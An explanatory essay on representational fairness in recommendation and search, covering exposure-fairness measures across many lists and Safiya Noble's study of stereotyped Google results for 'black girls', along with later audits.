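# Representational fairness in recommendation: why stereotype harms cannot be averaged away across lists

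## Lists, the people they affect, and two kinds of harm

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, such as films on a streaming service's home page or posts in a social media feed, usually based on that person's past behaviour. Representational fairness concerns how these lists depict people. Most research on the fairness of recommender systems is about how they distribute goods such as attention or income. Depiction is a separate issue because a list can divide attention fairly among everyone competing for it and still give its reader a false or insulting idea of some group.

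### From scores to a list

Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, describe the task in general terms: there is a stock of items and a person with a need, and the system must present items that help to meet it. It starts by giving each item a score, which is an estimate of how useful the item would be to this person now. One long-standing way to get scores, collaborative filtering, ignores what the items contain and works from a large table of who watched, bought or rated what. Most cells of the table are empty, since nobody has seen most films, and the system has to guess what belongs in them. It may look for people with similar histories and average their ratings. Or it may learn a short row of numbers, an embedding, for every person and every item, such that multiplying the two rows place by place and adding up the products comes close to the ratings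 already in the table. If a viewer's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), a film at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a film at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. (Real embeddings are much longer, and nobody decides in advance what their numbers stand for.)

The system then sorts the items by score and shows the top few. Careful scoring is too slow for millions of items, so large services usually work in two passes. A fast method retrieves a pool of candidates, and a slower one ranks them. The social network X published the code of its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The notes to a May update, xAI's *x algorithm* (2026), describe the same two passes, in which a neural network adapted by xAI from its Grok-1 language model does the ranking.

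Many systems re-rank the list after scoring, changing its order or content, often to add variety. Under maximal marginal relevance, for example, the system fills the list from the top, weighing each item's score against its similarity to the items already placed. If a news story is in first place, another story on the same event can lose second place to a lower-scoring story on a different subject. An item's position therefore depends on the other items in the list as well as on its own score, and only one item can have the top place in any list.

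Search engines produce a page of results in much the same way. A searcher types a query, whereas a feed has to infer what its reader wants from earlier behaviour, but search engines also draw on a person's history, because a programmer and a herpetologist who both type "python" probably want different pages. Ekstrand and colleagues treat search and recommendation together for this reason, as "information access systems". The definition of "recommender system" in the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions* reproduces, also expressly covers information that an online platform prioritises in response to a user's search. A "list" can therefore be a feed, a row of films or a page of image results, as long as it is what one person sees on one occasion.

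Each such occasion is a recommendation opportunity, and a popular service has an enormous number of them. Ekstrand and colleagues contrast this with bank lending, the standard example in research on algorithmic fairness, where the usual analysis assumes one decision per applicant, all made at the same time. A song that misses the top place in tonight's list may take it tomorrow, or in another listener's list a second later. The service can therefore make up for a low placement in one list with a higher one in another, while a bank that has just refused someone a mortgage cannot make up for the refusal in this way.

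### Consumers, providers and information subjects

*Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017) identifies three parties with a stake in a recommender: consumers, who receive the recommendations; providers, who supply or stand behind the items and gain when a consumer chooses one; and the platform, which runs the system and gets some benefit from matching the other two. A recommender may need to be fair to consumers, providers, or both. In Burke's example, a job site might need to show men and women with similar qualifications jobs at similar salaries, while also showing good candidates vacancies at minority-owned firms as often as vacancies elsewhere.

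That scheme leaves out people whom the items are about but who neither use the system nor supply anything to it. Ekstrand and colleagues call these people information subjects, and their standard example is an image search for "CEO". If a student runs that search to find a picture for a class presentation, the student is the consumer. The providers are the photo agencies, newspapers and companies that compete to have their pictures shown. The information subjects are the people in the photographs and the wider groups they represent, including women who run companies but do not appear in the results.

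The page may serve these parties very differently. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) describes a 2015 University of Washington study in which women made up 11 per cent of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO", against 27 per cent of actual chief executives in the United States. Google later reworked its results, so the figure is out of date. The student may well have been satisfied with such a page, having found a usable picture. The providers may have had no cause for complaint either. If two agencies split the top ten places equally and both fill them with photographs of men, the agencies get equal exposure, meaning the attention their pictures can expect from their positions, but the page still underrepresents women among chief executives.

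A person's role depends on the list, and one person can have more than one role in the same list. A job-seeker browsing vacancies is a consumer. When a recruiter searches for candidates, the job-seeker is both a provider and an information subject, because they posted the profile and it describes them.

Later papers add to Burke's list of parties but do not quite agree on where information subjects belong. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, name subjects as a separate group and give the example of communities affected by the events in a news article. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, add people further along the chain, such as the songwriter behind a recommended recording or the children whose teacher picks books from a recommended list. They also include a class of third parties, whom the system affects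 even though they never deal with it directly. A woman executive who has never searched for "CEO" would fit this class, although their example is a government agency that polices discrimination in hiring.

### Crawford's distinction

The women missing from the page are harmed even though they have not directly lost a job or a loan. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, named this kind of harm in a 2017 keynote at the machine learning conference then known as NIPS. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reported the talk's two central definitions. An allocative harm occurs "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", as when a bank's software keeps turning down women for mortgages. A representational harm occurs when a system helps to "reinforce the subordination of some groups" because of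 who they are, for instance by repeating a stereotype, whether or not anyone loses a resource. For example, Google Photos had labelled Black people as gorillas, which was a representational harm even though nobody's income depended on the label.

Crawford complained that computer science had studied almost nothing except allocation. In an interview with Microsoft Research (2018), Crawford described going through the field's papers on bias with Solon Barocas, Hanna Wallach and Aaron Shapiro, and finding that the papers treated a system as biased when it denied somebody a job, bail or credit. This focus is understandable. Notes on the keynote slides at Packt Hub describe allocation as immediate, tied to a specific decision and easy to count, while representation affects attitudes and beliefs over a long period and is hard to formalise. Unlike a refused mortgage, a slightly firmer belief that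 executives are men leaves no record.

The two harms can occur together. Crawford's example was Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that Google searches for names associated with Black Americans tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees such an advertisement may reject the applicant, which is an allocative harm caused by a depiction. But Crawford held that the association of Black people with crime also does damage outside hiring, by affecting how others see and understand them. The slides go further and put representation at the root of allocative harm in general. The distinction between the two harms doesn't depend on that much larger claim, because if the depiction is wrong in itself, it remains wrong even when no employer sees the page.

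Ekstrand and colleagues apply the distinction to search and recommendation. They call allocative harm distributional harm, also known as distributive harm. The good being distributed depends on who receives it. Providers and subjects receive exposure and the money or reputation that follows from it, while consumers receive information that is more or less useful to them. A representational harm occurs when the system misrepresents a user, an item or the "information space", their term for everything there is to find.

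### False labels and lopsided lists

Crawford's slides sorted representational harms under five headings: stereotyping, failures of recognition, denigration, under-representation and ex-nomination, a term from cultural criticism for a dominant group passing as the norm that needs no name. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, review later schemes that keep much of this classification. In one, for automatic image tagging, tagging a female doctor as "nurse" is stereotyping, and failing to tag people in hijabs as "person" is erasure. These headings describe what happens to the group. Ekstrand and colleagues instead classify harms by where in the output the fault lies, which is more useful to anyone who has to repair a recommender.

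A system may misdescribe an item or a person, which they call direct misrepresentation. For example, a catalogue may give an author the wrong gender or fail to mark a children's book as one. The second mistake also loses the author readers, because parents who browse the children's section will not find the book, so a single labelling error can do both kinds of harm. Another of their examples is a search page that showed a row of photographs under the heading "Famous Cherokee Indians", although most of the celebrities pictured had no documented Cherokee ancestry. The celebrities probably suffered little, but the page harmed the Cherokee nation by giving readers a false idea of what it means to be Cherokee.

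Direct misrepresentation is easy to define because one can check the label against the facts, but unfair composition of a result set is harder to define because every item may be accurate. Each photograph on the "CEO" page may show a real chief executive with the right name under it, and the page can still mislead through its selection of executives, which inspecting the photographs one at a time would not reveal. Recommenders can have the same fault. A film service might infer from a few titles that a viewer wants "guy" movies, and fill the list with them instead of films closer to the viewer's actual taste.

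Drawing on Safiya Noble's study of stereotypes in Google search, Ekstrand and colleagues give three ways a result set's composition can be unfair. It can reinforce stereotypes, give an inaccurate picture of what exists, or bias the reader's sense of what is possible. Correcting the second can conflict with correcting the third. On the 2015 figures, a page of ten pictures would show about one woman if it matched the search results, about three if it matched actual American chief executives, and five if it matched the general population. Three is accurate, but five might be better for a girl wondering whether she could run a company. Ekstrand and colleagues leave the problem open. Crawford had raised a similar point in the keynote, asking whose idea of neutrality a corrected list follows. Calling a list's composition unfair therefore always assumes some target, and that target can't be determined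 from the data.

### Three meanings of one word

"Representation" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, because researchers use it for three different things.

In "representational harm", "representation" means depiction, what a reader sees. In machine learning it more often means an internal encoding of a person or item, such as the embeddings described above, and research on "fair representation learning" tries to remove information about group membership from such encodings. An embedding can contain a stereotype, but readers never see the embedding, and the effect of its bias on people depends on the rest of the system. It might lower the scores of books by women and so reduce their authors' exposure, which is a distributive harm. It might produce a stereotyped page of images. Or a later step such as re-ranking might cancel it out. Herlihy and colleagues cite a study of a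 restaurant recommender built on a language model in which the bias did affect the output. Names with ties to the Black community tended to lower the price range of the restaurants it suggested. A system with unbiased embeddings can also produce a stereotyped page, because if nearly all the photographs in the stock show men, it will still return a page of men.

"Representation" can also mean a group's share of the places in a list, as when people say that women are under-represented. To measure this share, one counts the group's items, divides by the length of the list (perhaps giving more weight to the top places) and compares the result with a target. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that researchers may care about a skewed share because it gives readers a skewed view or because it is a proxy for lost exposure. Crawford's slides listed under-representation among the representational harms,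 so share and depiction are related, but a group's share can improve when its depiction does not. In the Microsoft Research interview, Crawford remarked that the first woman in an image search for "CEO" was quite often CEO Barbie. A program that counted the doll as a woman would record an improvement in women's share of the page. It seems safest to say "embedding" for the encoding and "share" for the count, and to keep "representational" for depiction.

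Which fairness requirements may a system meet on average, and which must it meet in every list? Fairness to providers may demand only an aggregate requirement, a condition on the total or average over many lists, because a service with millions of recommendation opportunities can often make up a shortfall in exposure later. Ekstrand and colleagues suspect that information subjects may need a per-list requirement, a condition that each list has to satisfy by itself.

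## How exposure is shared out fairly across many lists

Only one item can be first in a list, so a single list can't give two equally good providers the same exposure. Economists call a good rivalrous when one party's use of it leaves less for others, and Ekstrand and colleagues apply the idea to positions in a list. Consumers seldom compete in this way, since giving one listener a good playlist doesn't make another listener's playlist worse.

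Places in a list also get very unequal attention. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, cite an estimate that the first result on Google gets about 30 per cent of all clicks and the whole first page about 90 per cent. A tiny difference in score can therefore produce a large difference in exposure. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, imagine four gig workers who are equally suitable for a job but get scores of 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 from a model trained on biased records. The top two belong to one group and the bottom two to another. If the four places draw 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 per cent of the employer's attention, the first group gets four times the exposure of the second because of a gap of 0.02 in average score. No other order would give the groups equal exposure, because the first place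 draws more attention than the other three combined.

Distributive group fairness, which requires that groups receive proper shares of a good, is thus impossible in this list but may still be possible over a series of lists.

### Two candidates and a hundred visits

Suppose a recruitment site shows employers two equally suitable electricians, A and B. The upper place draws 70 per cent of a visitor's attention and the lower place 30 per cent. If one visitor's whole attention counts as one unit, always listing A first gives A 70 units over 100 visits and B 30. If the site swaps the two at every visit, each gets 50 × 0.7 + 50 × 0.3 = 50 units.

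Every one of those hundred lists is still unequal. The totals are equal because of offsetting, which means counting a surplus in one list against a shortfall in another. Employers lose nothing, since either electrician would do the job equally well. The site doesn't need to know how attention divides between the two places, because alternation still gives each candidate 50 units if the true split is 90 to 10.

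### What a provider is due

Two equal providers can take turns, but a site with thousands of unequal providers needs a rule for how much exposure each should get. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) base their rule on the principle of equity in economics and psychology, which holds that people should receive in proportion to what they contribute. They measure what a provider deserves by its relevance (in practice, the system's own estimate of relevance) and require attention to be proportional to it. A single list can rarely meet this requirement, so they apply it to totals over a series of lists and call the result amortized fairness.

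Scale attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1 in every list. Let A₁ be the attention that provider 1 receives over the whole series, and R₁ the provider's relevance added up over the same lists. The series is fair if, for every pair of providers,

A₁ / R₁ = A₂ / R₂

and its unfairness is the sum of everyone's gap between attention received and attention due:

|A₁ − R₁| + |A₂ − R₂| + … + |Aₙ − Rₙ|

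Each electrician has a relevance of 0.5 per visit. After one visit they have received 0.7 and 0.3 of the exposure, so unfairness is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Swapping their positions at the second visit brings unfairness back to zero. If the order stays fixed, unfairness grows by 0.4 with each visit and reaches 40 after 100 visits.

The rule also covers candidates of unequal relevance. If A's relevance is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, A is due 60 units and B 40, and the site can deliver this by putting A first on 75 visits and B first on 25. Employers now lose a little, because they see the weaker candidate first on a quarter of visits. The result now also depends on the assumed attention split. If the true split is 90 to 10, the same schedule gives A 70 units. Some exposure targets cannot be delivered at all. With relevances of 0.8 and 0.2, A is due 80 units, but under the assumed split even the top place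 on every visit yields only 70.

Biega and colleagues tested the idea on Airbnb listings, using guests' ratings as relevance and reordering each new list to account for earlier ones. When they assumed that only the first position drew attention and allowed any loss of ranking quality, unfairness fell close to zero about once every n lists, where n is the number of listings. Geneva had 1,728 listings and Hong Kong had 4,529, so a host might wait through thousands of searches to appear first.

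Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, use chance instead of a running account. Their system draws a fresh order at random each time it answers a request. An item's expected exposure is its average exposure over all the orders that the system might show, weighted by how likely each order is:

e₁ = sum over all orders of (probability of the order × exposure of item 1 in that order)

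Their principle is that, for any one request, items of the same relevance should have the same expected exposure. They find the amount by imagining an ideal system that always puts more relevant items above less relevant ones and shuffles the ties. In one of their models of reading, a person who has looked at one place goes on to the next with probability γ, so that successive places have exposures of 1, γ, γ² and so on. If m items are relevant and all the others are not, each relevant item is due the average of the first m places:

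t₁ = (1 + γ + … + γᵐ⁻¹) / m = (1 − γᵐ) / (m(1 − γ))

With two relevant items and γ = 0.5, each is due an exposure of 0.75. The system's error is the sum of the squared differences between expected and due exposure, (e₁ − t₁)² + (e₂ − t₂)² + …, over all items. For the two electricians with the 70–30 split, if a coin toss at each visit decides the order, each has an expected exposure of 0.5, which is their due, so the error is zero. A fixed order gives an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

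Multiplying out the squares separates two possible faults in a system. One part of the error, which Diaz and colleagues call disparity, grows as exposure concentrates on a few items. Another part shrinks as relevant items get more of the exposure. Randomly ordering everyone listed on the site would almost remove the disparity, but the employer looking for an electrician would mostly see plumbers and accountants.

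Amortized fairness and equal expected exposure treat equally relevant candidates the same way, but they differ when relevance differs. Under amortized fairness, the electricians with relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 are due 60 and 40 units. If those relevances count as different grades, expected exposure requires the better candidate to always come first, so the fixed order is ideal and they are due 70 and 30. Biega and colleagues wanted to stop small differences in merit from turning into large differences in attention, which equal expected exposure does only within a grade.

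They also sum exposure over different sets of requests. Amortized fairness, in its original form, sums over all requests, so a site could make up an electrician's missing exposure in searches for carpenters, where it is useless. Diaz and colleagues prevent this by totalling exposure separately for each request. But as Ekstrand and colleagues point out, this requires requests to recur, and in a personalised feed almost every request is unique. An equal chance of exposure also doesn't guarantee equal exposure. After 100 coin tosses, each electrician's exposure will usually be within about four units of 50, but after a single toss one has 0.7 and the other 0.3.

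### Exposure fairness in 2026

In the same year as Biega and colleagues, Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims independently proposed a version for groups, called fairness of exposure. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) credits both works with turning fairness in ranking into an allocation problem, which is still how most researchers see it. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) describes fairness of exposure as the most common fairness objective for rankings. Exposure can also be totaled across users at one time, rather than accumulated over time. In *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026), a provider's exposure is the sum over all users' lists, and the default target gives every provider an equal chance of exposure. A surplus in one person's list can then offset a shortfall in another's.

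Researchers have not agreed on what fair exposure should aim for. Some prefer max-min fairness, which puts improvements for the worst-off providers first, and *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* warns that whether a system is judged fair can depend on which principle the evaluator adopts. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), a thesis that examines eight families of measures for individual items, found that some consistently give near-perfect scores even when exposure is highly unequal. So even total exposure across lists may be unfair when the score is good.

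Consumers can also have claims of this kind when items are scarce. In *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis discuss event tickets, medical appointments and course seats, where recommending an item to one person may take it from another. They describe methods that apply offsetting to consumers by compensating people who missed something they wanted.

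Moving a neglected provider up in a later list can make that list worse for the reader who receives it, and how much worse varies. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, built a prototype recommender for arXiv preprints. When it showed each reader only the best match, more than 47 per cent of preprints on average had less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of reaching anyone. Greenwood and colleagues proved, for a model with two types of reader with opposite tastes, that helping such items harms readers least when the two types are equally common, and the prototype showed the same pattern. When tastes differ, a neglected preprint probably has readers who want it, but when everyone wants the same few preprints, showing a different one gives some reader a worse recommendation.

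### When a later surplus makes up for an earlier shortfall

It is fair to ask candidate B to accept 30 per cent of the attention today in return for 70 per cent tomorrow if three conditions hold. B must be the one who receives the later surplus. The later exposure must be worth roughly as much as the exposure B missed. And B's claim must be to a share of the total exposure rather than to exposure in any particular list.

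A group measure can count one person's surplus exposure as making up for another person's shortfall. If a site shows too few women electricians in one list and more in the next, women's total exposure may be right even though a woman left out of the first list never appears in a later one. Biega and colleagues note that fairness to every individual implies fairness to the group, but not the reverse. Adding up individual gaps can also miss the problem, because the sum may be low even when one person's gap is large. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Biega co-authored, therefore uses the largest individual gap instead of the sum.

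Fairness also depends on whether the system tracks exposure by item or by seller. Patro and colleagues give the example of two sellers with two items each, where the system gives every item a quarter of the recommendations. If one seller secretly lists a copy of an item, each of the five items gets a fifth, and that seller's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Dividing exposure equally between sellers would prevent this gain.

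Extra exposure later can't make up for a lack of it now if the provider has gone out of business by then. Patro and colleagues warn that denying small providers early exposure may threaten their survival. Early exposure also tends to compound, because clicks raise an item's estimated relevance. Under amortized fairness, a higher estimate also raises the attention the item is due, so an item that gets early exposure by chance can end up entitled to more.

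Exposure in one list may not be worth the same as exposure in another, most obviously because the lists appear at different times. Suppose that A and B both want one advertised job, and the site puts A first for the first 50 visits and B first for the next 50, so that their totals would be equal after 100 visits. If the advertisement closes after 50, A has had 35 units of exposure and B has had 15, and B never gets the visits that would have made up the difference. Swapping the order at every visit would have given them 25 each, so a site can reduce this risk by evening out exposure quickly, but not if the employer looks only once.

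News loses its value more gradually. In another of Patro and colleagues' examples, two agencies publish equally good reports of the same event. The first agency gets 60 per cent of the attention in the first period and 40 per cent in the second, and the other gets the reverse, so their total exposure is equal. But readers' interest has halved by the second period. Weighted by interest, the first agency gets 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the other gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

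Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, propose averaging income across lists instead of exposure. They define income as each unit of exposure multiplied by its value in the circumstances, and require total income to be proportional to relevance. In simulations based partly on real advertising and shopping logs, their method produced fairer incomes than the rival methods tested. It works only if the platform can estimate what exposure is worth at a given moment.

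Exposure also depends on who sees the list. Patro and colleagues describe two employers who each see a list of three workers, where the places carry exposure of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first employer sees a red worker above two blue ones, and the second sees a blue worker above two red ones, so each group gets a total of 1. But the second employer discriminates against blue workers and skips the one at the top, so the place that was meant to make up for the blue group's lower exposure in the first list gives it none. The red workers below effectively move up a place, and red's total rises to 1.5 while blue's falls to 0.4.

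Some exposure is worse than none. Balagopalan and colleagues observe that earlier measures treat all attention as good, although nobody wants to come first in a search with a negative meaning. Suppose that two dentists appear in a search for good dentists and again, in reverse order, in a search for bad ones. With the 70–30 split, each has one unit of exposure in total. If attention in the second search counts as negative, the dentist ranked first in the search for good dentists has 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the other has 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. In their experiments, ignoring this distinction often made rankings look fairer than they were, especially between groups, an effect they call fairwashing. A negative weight makes the totals show the difference between the dentists, provided that someone has correctly judged which searches are harmful and how harmful.

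Better weights can't help when someone has a claim to fair treatment in a particular list rather than to a share of exposure. A musician who depends on royalties has no claim to be in any one listener's list tonight, and a larger audience next week may serve just as well. Ekstrand and colleagues accept averaging only where total benefit over time is the right thing to measure, and they give lists of job candidates as a case where each list may have to be fair to protected groups. A woman who applies to a firm has a claim to fair consideration for that job. If the firm's list ranks her low because she is a woman, a high place in another firm's list may get her a different job, but the first firm still hasn't considered her fairly.

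## Noble's study of stereotypes in Google search

The best-known study of demeaning lists is Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), which examined the results Google returned when people searched for the name of a group, above all "black girls". Unlike job applicants, who want a place in an employer's list, the people these results demeaned had not applied for anything. Noble, a scholar of information at UCLA who had earlier worked in advertising, argued that Google's ranking gave old racist and sexist stereotypes the authority of a neutral source.

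### The searches

Noble first searched Google for "black girls" in 2009, at a friend's suggestion. The results were pornographic, but she thought this was an aberration that might pass. In spring 2011, while looking for something to do with her preteen stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, she tried the search again. It returned another page of pornography, and she closed the laptop before the girls could see it. She had expected her history of reading Black feminist texts online to affect the results, but it hadn't.

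The results page that Noble analysed most closely dates from 18 September 2011. Her article *Google Search* (2013) classes half of the first ten results as sexualised or pornographic, although the search had not included the words "porn" or "sex". Three results were blogs about the social or cultural lives of Black women and girls, and one led to a British band of white men called Black Girls. The advertisements beside the results were all pornographic or heavily sexual. The women in them appeared to be adults, but such sites call adult women "girls", so a child looking for people like herself would have found them too.

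Noble also ran the search with her university students, as she described in *What Search Engines Say About Women* (2012), an article for the feminist magazine *Bitch*. The students assumed they had made a mistake, so they put the words in quotation marks and made sure the computer wasn't logged in to anyone's account. The top result changed from one year to the next, but it was pornographic both times. One semester Black Girls Rock!, a non-profit organisation for young women of colour, also ranked high. It was promoting a television special at the time, and Noble thought the extra visitors had helped raise its ranking.

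Searches for other groups had similar problems. "Latinas" and "Asian women" brought up pornography, dating sites and fetishes, while "black women" led to pages about angry Black women and articles on why Black women were supposedly less attractive. According to an excerpt from the book in Time, Noble found in 2013 that searches for Asian, Indian, Latina and white girls also sexualised or commercialised their identities, or treated them as curiosities. She also collected Google's automatic suggestions, and the book's cover lists endings for "why are black women so", including "angry", "loud" and "lazy", but also "attractive" and "confident". In 2015 she searched for pictures of "professor style" while logged in to her own account and saw no professors who looked like her.

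Before the book appeared, Google changed the search results that had prompted it. Pornography stopped dominating the results for "black girls" in 2012, about five months after the *Bitch* article. Noble, who repeated the search at least once a month, didn't claim that her article had caused the change. Google began blocking explicit advertisements from its advertising service in 2014.

### How the page came about

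Noble begins her explanation with PageRank, the ranking method that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, based on academic citation. It treats a page as more important if many other pages link to it. Noble objects that citations are a poor guide even in scholarship, because a count includes papers that cite a work to reject it as well as those that build on it. Academic papers have at least passed some review before anyone cites them, whereas web pages can be linked to without any check. The number of links therefore measures how prominent a page is, which may have little to do with whether it is accurate or suitable.

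Clicks also affect later rankings, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose 1,000 people search for "black girls", 700 of them want pornography, and everyone clicks on the first result only if it is the kind they want. Putting a pornographic site first gets 700 clicks, and putting a community group first gets 300. A system that maximises clicks will put the pornographic site first, even if every Black girl who searches is among the 300. Noble likewise argued that even if all Black girls searched for themselves, people looking for pornography would still outnumber them. The pornographic site serves the average searcher in this example better, but it does not help a girl who wanted to read about people like herself.

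Businesses also work to improve their own rankings through search engine optimisation, by then a multibillion-dollar industry. The work includes rewriting pages and arranging links so that a site rises in searches for chosen words. Activists and pranksters have used similar methods. In 2005, a search for "miserable failure" brought up George W. Bush because people had coordinated their links. Noble argues that the pornography industry could afford to compete for the words "black girls", while most organisations serving actual Black girls could not. Black Girls Rock! seems to have competed successfully only with the help of a national television campaign.

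Google earns money from advertisers, who choose the search words beside which they want to appear and pay when someone clicks on their advertisement. It could therefore profit by selling space beside the name of a group to companies that sexualised it. Noble argues that advertising also shapes the unpaid results. She cites a paper that Brin and Page wrote as graduate students, in which they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". But a prediction about incentives can't show why these particular sites ranked where they did. Noble also cites a 2010 report by the group Consumer Watchdog that Google favoured its own services, such as YouTube and Google Maps, over competitors. That would be a commercial bias, but not one towards pornography. The evidence that money influenced what people saw is much stronger for the advertisements than for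 the unpaid results.

Noble also blames the makeup of the workforce. Google employed few Black women, and engineers could graduate without learning anything about the long history of stereotypes about them in American media. One of these is the "Jezebel", a stereotype of Black women as sexually insatiable that slaveholders used to excuse rape. When Noble taught this history to engineering students at UCLA, they were stunned that no earlier course had mentioned it. Staffing and education probably explain why Google left the page alone for years better than they explain how it arose. Staff who knew the history might have noticed the problem sooner, but the links and clicks behind the results would have been the same.

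Finally, Noble argues that people who trust a ranking will take whatever comes first to be the most popular or most credible information about the group. She cites Pew Research Center surveys from 2005 and 2012, in which 73 per cent of search engine users said that most or all of what they found was accurate and trustworthy, and about two-thirds called search engines fair and unbiased. Yet 62 per cent didn't know that some results were paid for and others weren't. The surveys covered search in general, though, so they can't show what anyone came to believe about Black girls after seeing the page.

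### What a documented page can show

In her dissertation, *Searching for black girls* (2012), Noble counted what was on the page and combined this with critical discourse analysis, a way of studying how words and images maintain relations of power. She opened the top result and the top advertisement, examined the page's wording and layout, and compared her findings with how American media had historically depicted Black women. She argues that her openly Black feminist perspective let her ask questions that other studies of search engines had missed, such as why a search for a group of children should return pornography at all.

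A single saved page is enough to establish that Google returned these results for an ordinary query. The history helps explain why they were demeaning. They repeated an old claim that Black women exist for others' sexual use, whereas the result about the British band was merely irrelevant.

The same page doesn't show how many people saw something similar. Noble describes her examples as "only a handful of illustrative searches" and acknowledges that results varied with a person's location, search history and filters. She thought that teaching in the Midwest might have affected what her classes saw. She also believed that results were mostly similar across users, and the repeated classroom searches give that some support. But several classes at one university are not a representative sample of Google's users, and Noble chose which queries to report.

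The results page also cannot show which cause mattered most. Links, clicks, optimisation and possibly advertising could each have moved pornography up, and they all operated together in a ranking system that Google kept secret. Separating their effects would require changing one while holding the others fixed, which only Google could do. Noble leaves open whether popularity, credibility, commercial interest or some combination put the results there. The searches therefore cannot prove her broader claim that racism was profitable for Google, which rests on her account of the company's business as a whole.

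### Is search only a mirror?

The most common objection is that Google was reflecting what people click on and what publishers write. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, made this argument to The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology companies. Shambo thought there wasn't enough material for Google to find from people writing for young Black women, and that pornography companies had done a better job of producing material it could associate with "Black girls". A Google spokesperson agreed that data from the web could bring biases in the wider culture into the company's products.

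Noble also discusses a 2013 United Nations campaign that printed Google's suggested searches over the mouths of women in photographs. The suggestions for "women should" included "stay at home" and "be slaves". The campaign treated them as evidence of what the public thought, and Noble objected that this blamed only the people searching and not the search engine.

One of Noble's replies is that popularity can't explain why pornography appeared when nobody had typed "porn". This reply is weak, because popularity does explain it in the example of the 1,000 searchers. If most people who type a phrase want pornography, a system can learn to show it even when the phrase doesn't include the word "porn".

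Noble's better reply is that popularity doesn't make a result true or appropriate. Google had also shown that it could choose not to reflect the web. In 2002 Benjamin Edelman and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard reported that it was removing neo-Nazi sites from its results to comply with local law, as in France and Germany. Yet when Jewish organisations complained about antisemitic sites in searches for "Jew", Google posted a note explaining that computers had chosen the results and suggesting a search for "Jewish people" instead. In 2012 Noble still found antisemitic sites mixed in with informative ones. Google may have had good reasons to remove pages only where the law required it, since a company that decides what may be said about every group has a great deal of power. But this was still a policy Google had chosen, so its results didn't simply reflect the web.

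It also matters whose behaviour the results reflect. Noble told The Markup that search engines had not shown Black culture the way the many Black communities online presented it. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* reports a related pattern in pictures of women of different nationalities. It compared results for "Brazilian women" with those for the same phrase in Portuguese, and linked the sexualised portrayals to a foreign, English-speaking audience. If so, the English results may reflect how foreigners look for Brazilian women more than how Brazilians see them.

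The mirror objection affects how much blame Google deserves and who should fix the problem. Shambo, for instance, thought that Google should change its advertising tool and that Black-owned businesses should publish more. The objection matters much less to the girl reading the page, because she sees the same description of herself whether it came from an engineer's decision or other users' clicks.

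### Corrected queries and later audits

Noble also answers the objection that Google fixed the searches she complained about. She says the company treats each case as a separate glitch and denies responsibility, then turns out to be able to change the result. In June 2016 Kabir Ali, a Black teenager in Virginia, posted a video in which an image search for "three black teenagers" returned police mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures. Google described the results as an anomaly beyond its control. One of Ali's followers later found that the search for white teenagers now included a picture of a white teenager as a criminal and more wholesome pictures of Black teenagers. Adding a white suspect makes the two searches more equal but doesn't help the Black teenagers in the mug shots.

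By July 2020, an ordinary Google search for "Black girls" led to organisations such as Black Girls Code. That month, The Markup checked whether other Google products still associated the phrase with pornography. Its reporters entered "Black girls" into Keyword Planner, a tool that suggests search words to advertisers. Google's filter marked 203 of the 435 suggestions, or 47 per cent, as "adult ideas", and many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. Most suggestions for Latina and Asian girls, and for Black, Latino and Asian boys, were also pornographic. The tool returned no suggestions for "White girls" or "White boys".

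Google removed the terms and said that its filters had failed. It added that it would not necessarily have approved advertisements using the terms. The tool was meant for advertisers rather than girls looking for information, so its suggestions weren't the same harm as the 2011 page. But they do support Noble's view that the problem was wider than one query, because eight years after Google had fixed the search results, a related product still connected the same words with pornography. The Markup also pointed out that the tool gave little help to anyone trying to reach young Black people with other products.

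The same summer, Urman and Makhortykh (2022), in *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, ran the kind of systematic test that Noble's method could not provide. They combined 242 names of national, ethnic, regional and religious groups with each of seven words, such as "women", "men", "girls" and "people", to make 1,694 queries. Their software ran all of these on nine days between 21 July and 5 August 2020, from servers in Washington and Dublin, and saved the first page of results each time. To minimise personalisation, they avoided using a browser with anyone's history in it.

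More than 80 per cent of the advertisements appeared on searches about women. Over 90 per cent of all advertisements led to dating sites or sites offering so-called mail-order brides, and many of these sites specialised in women from poorer countries. Urman and Makhortykh measured how closely the names of groups were associated with words about appearance in the unpaid results, and found that these results sexualised women, particularly those from the Global South and East. This counters the charge that Noble had picked a few unusual queries. However, an association measured across thousands of pages doesn't show how bad any one page was.

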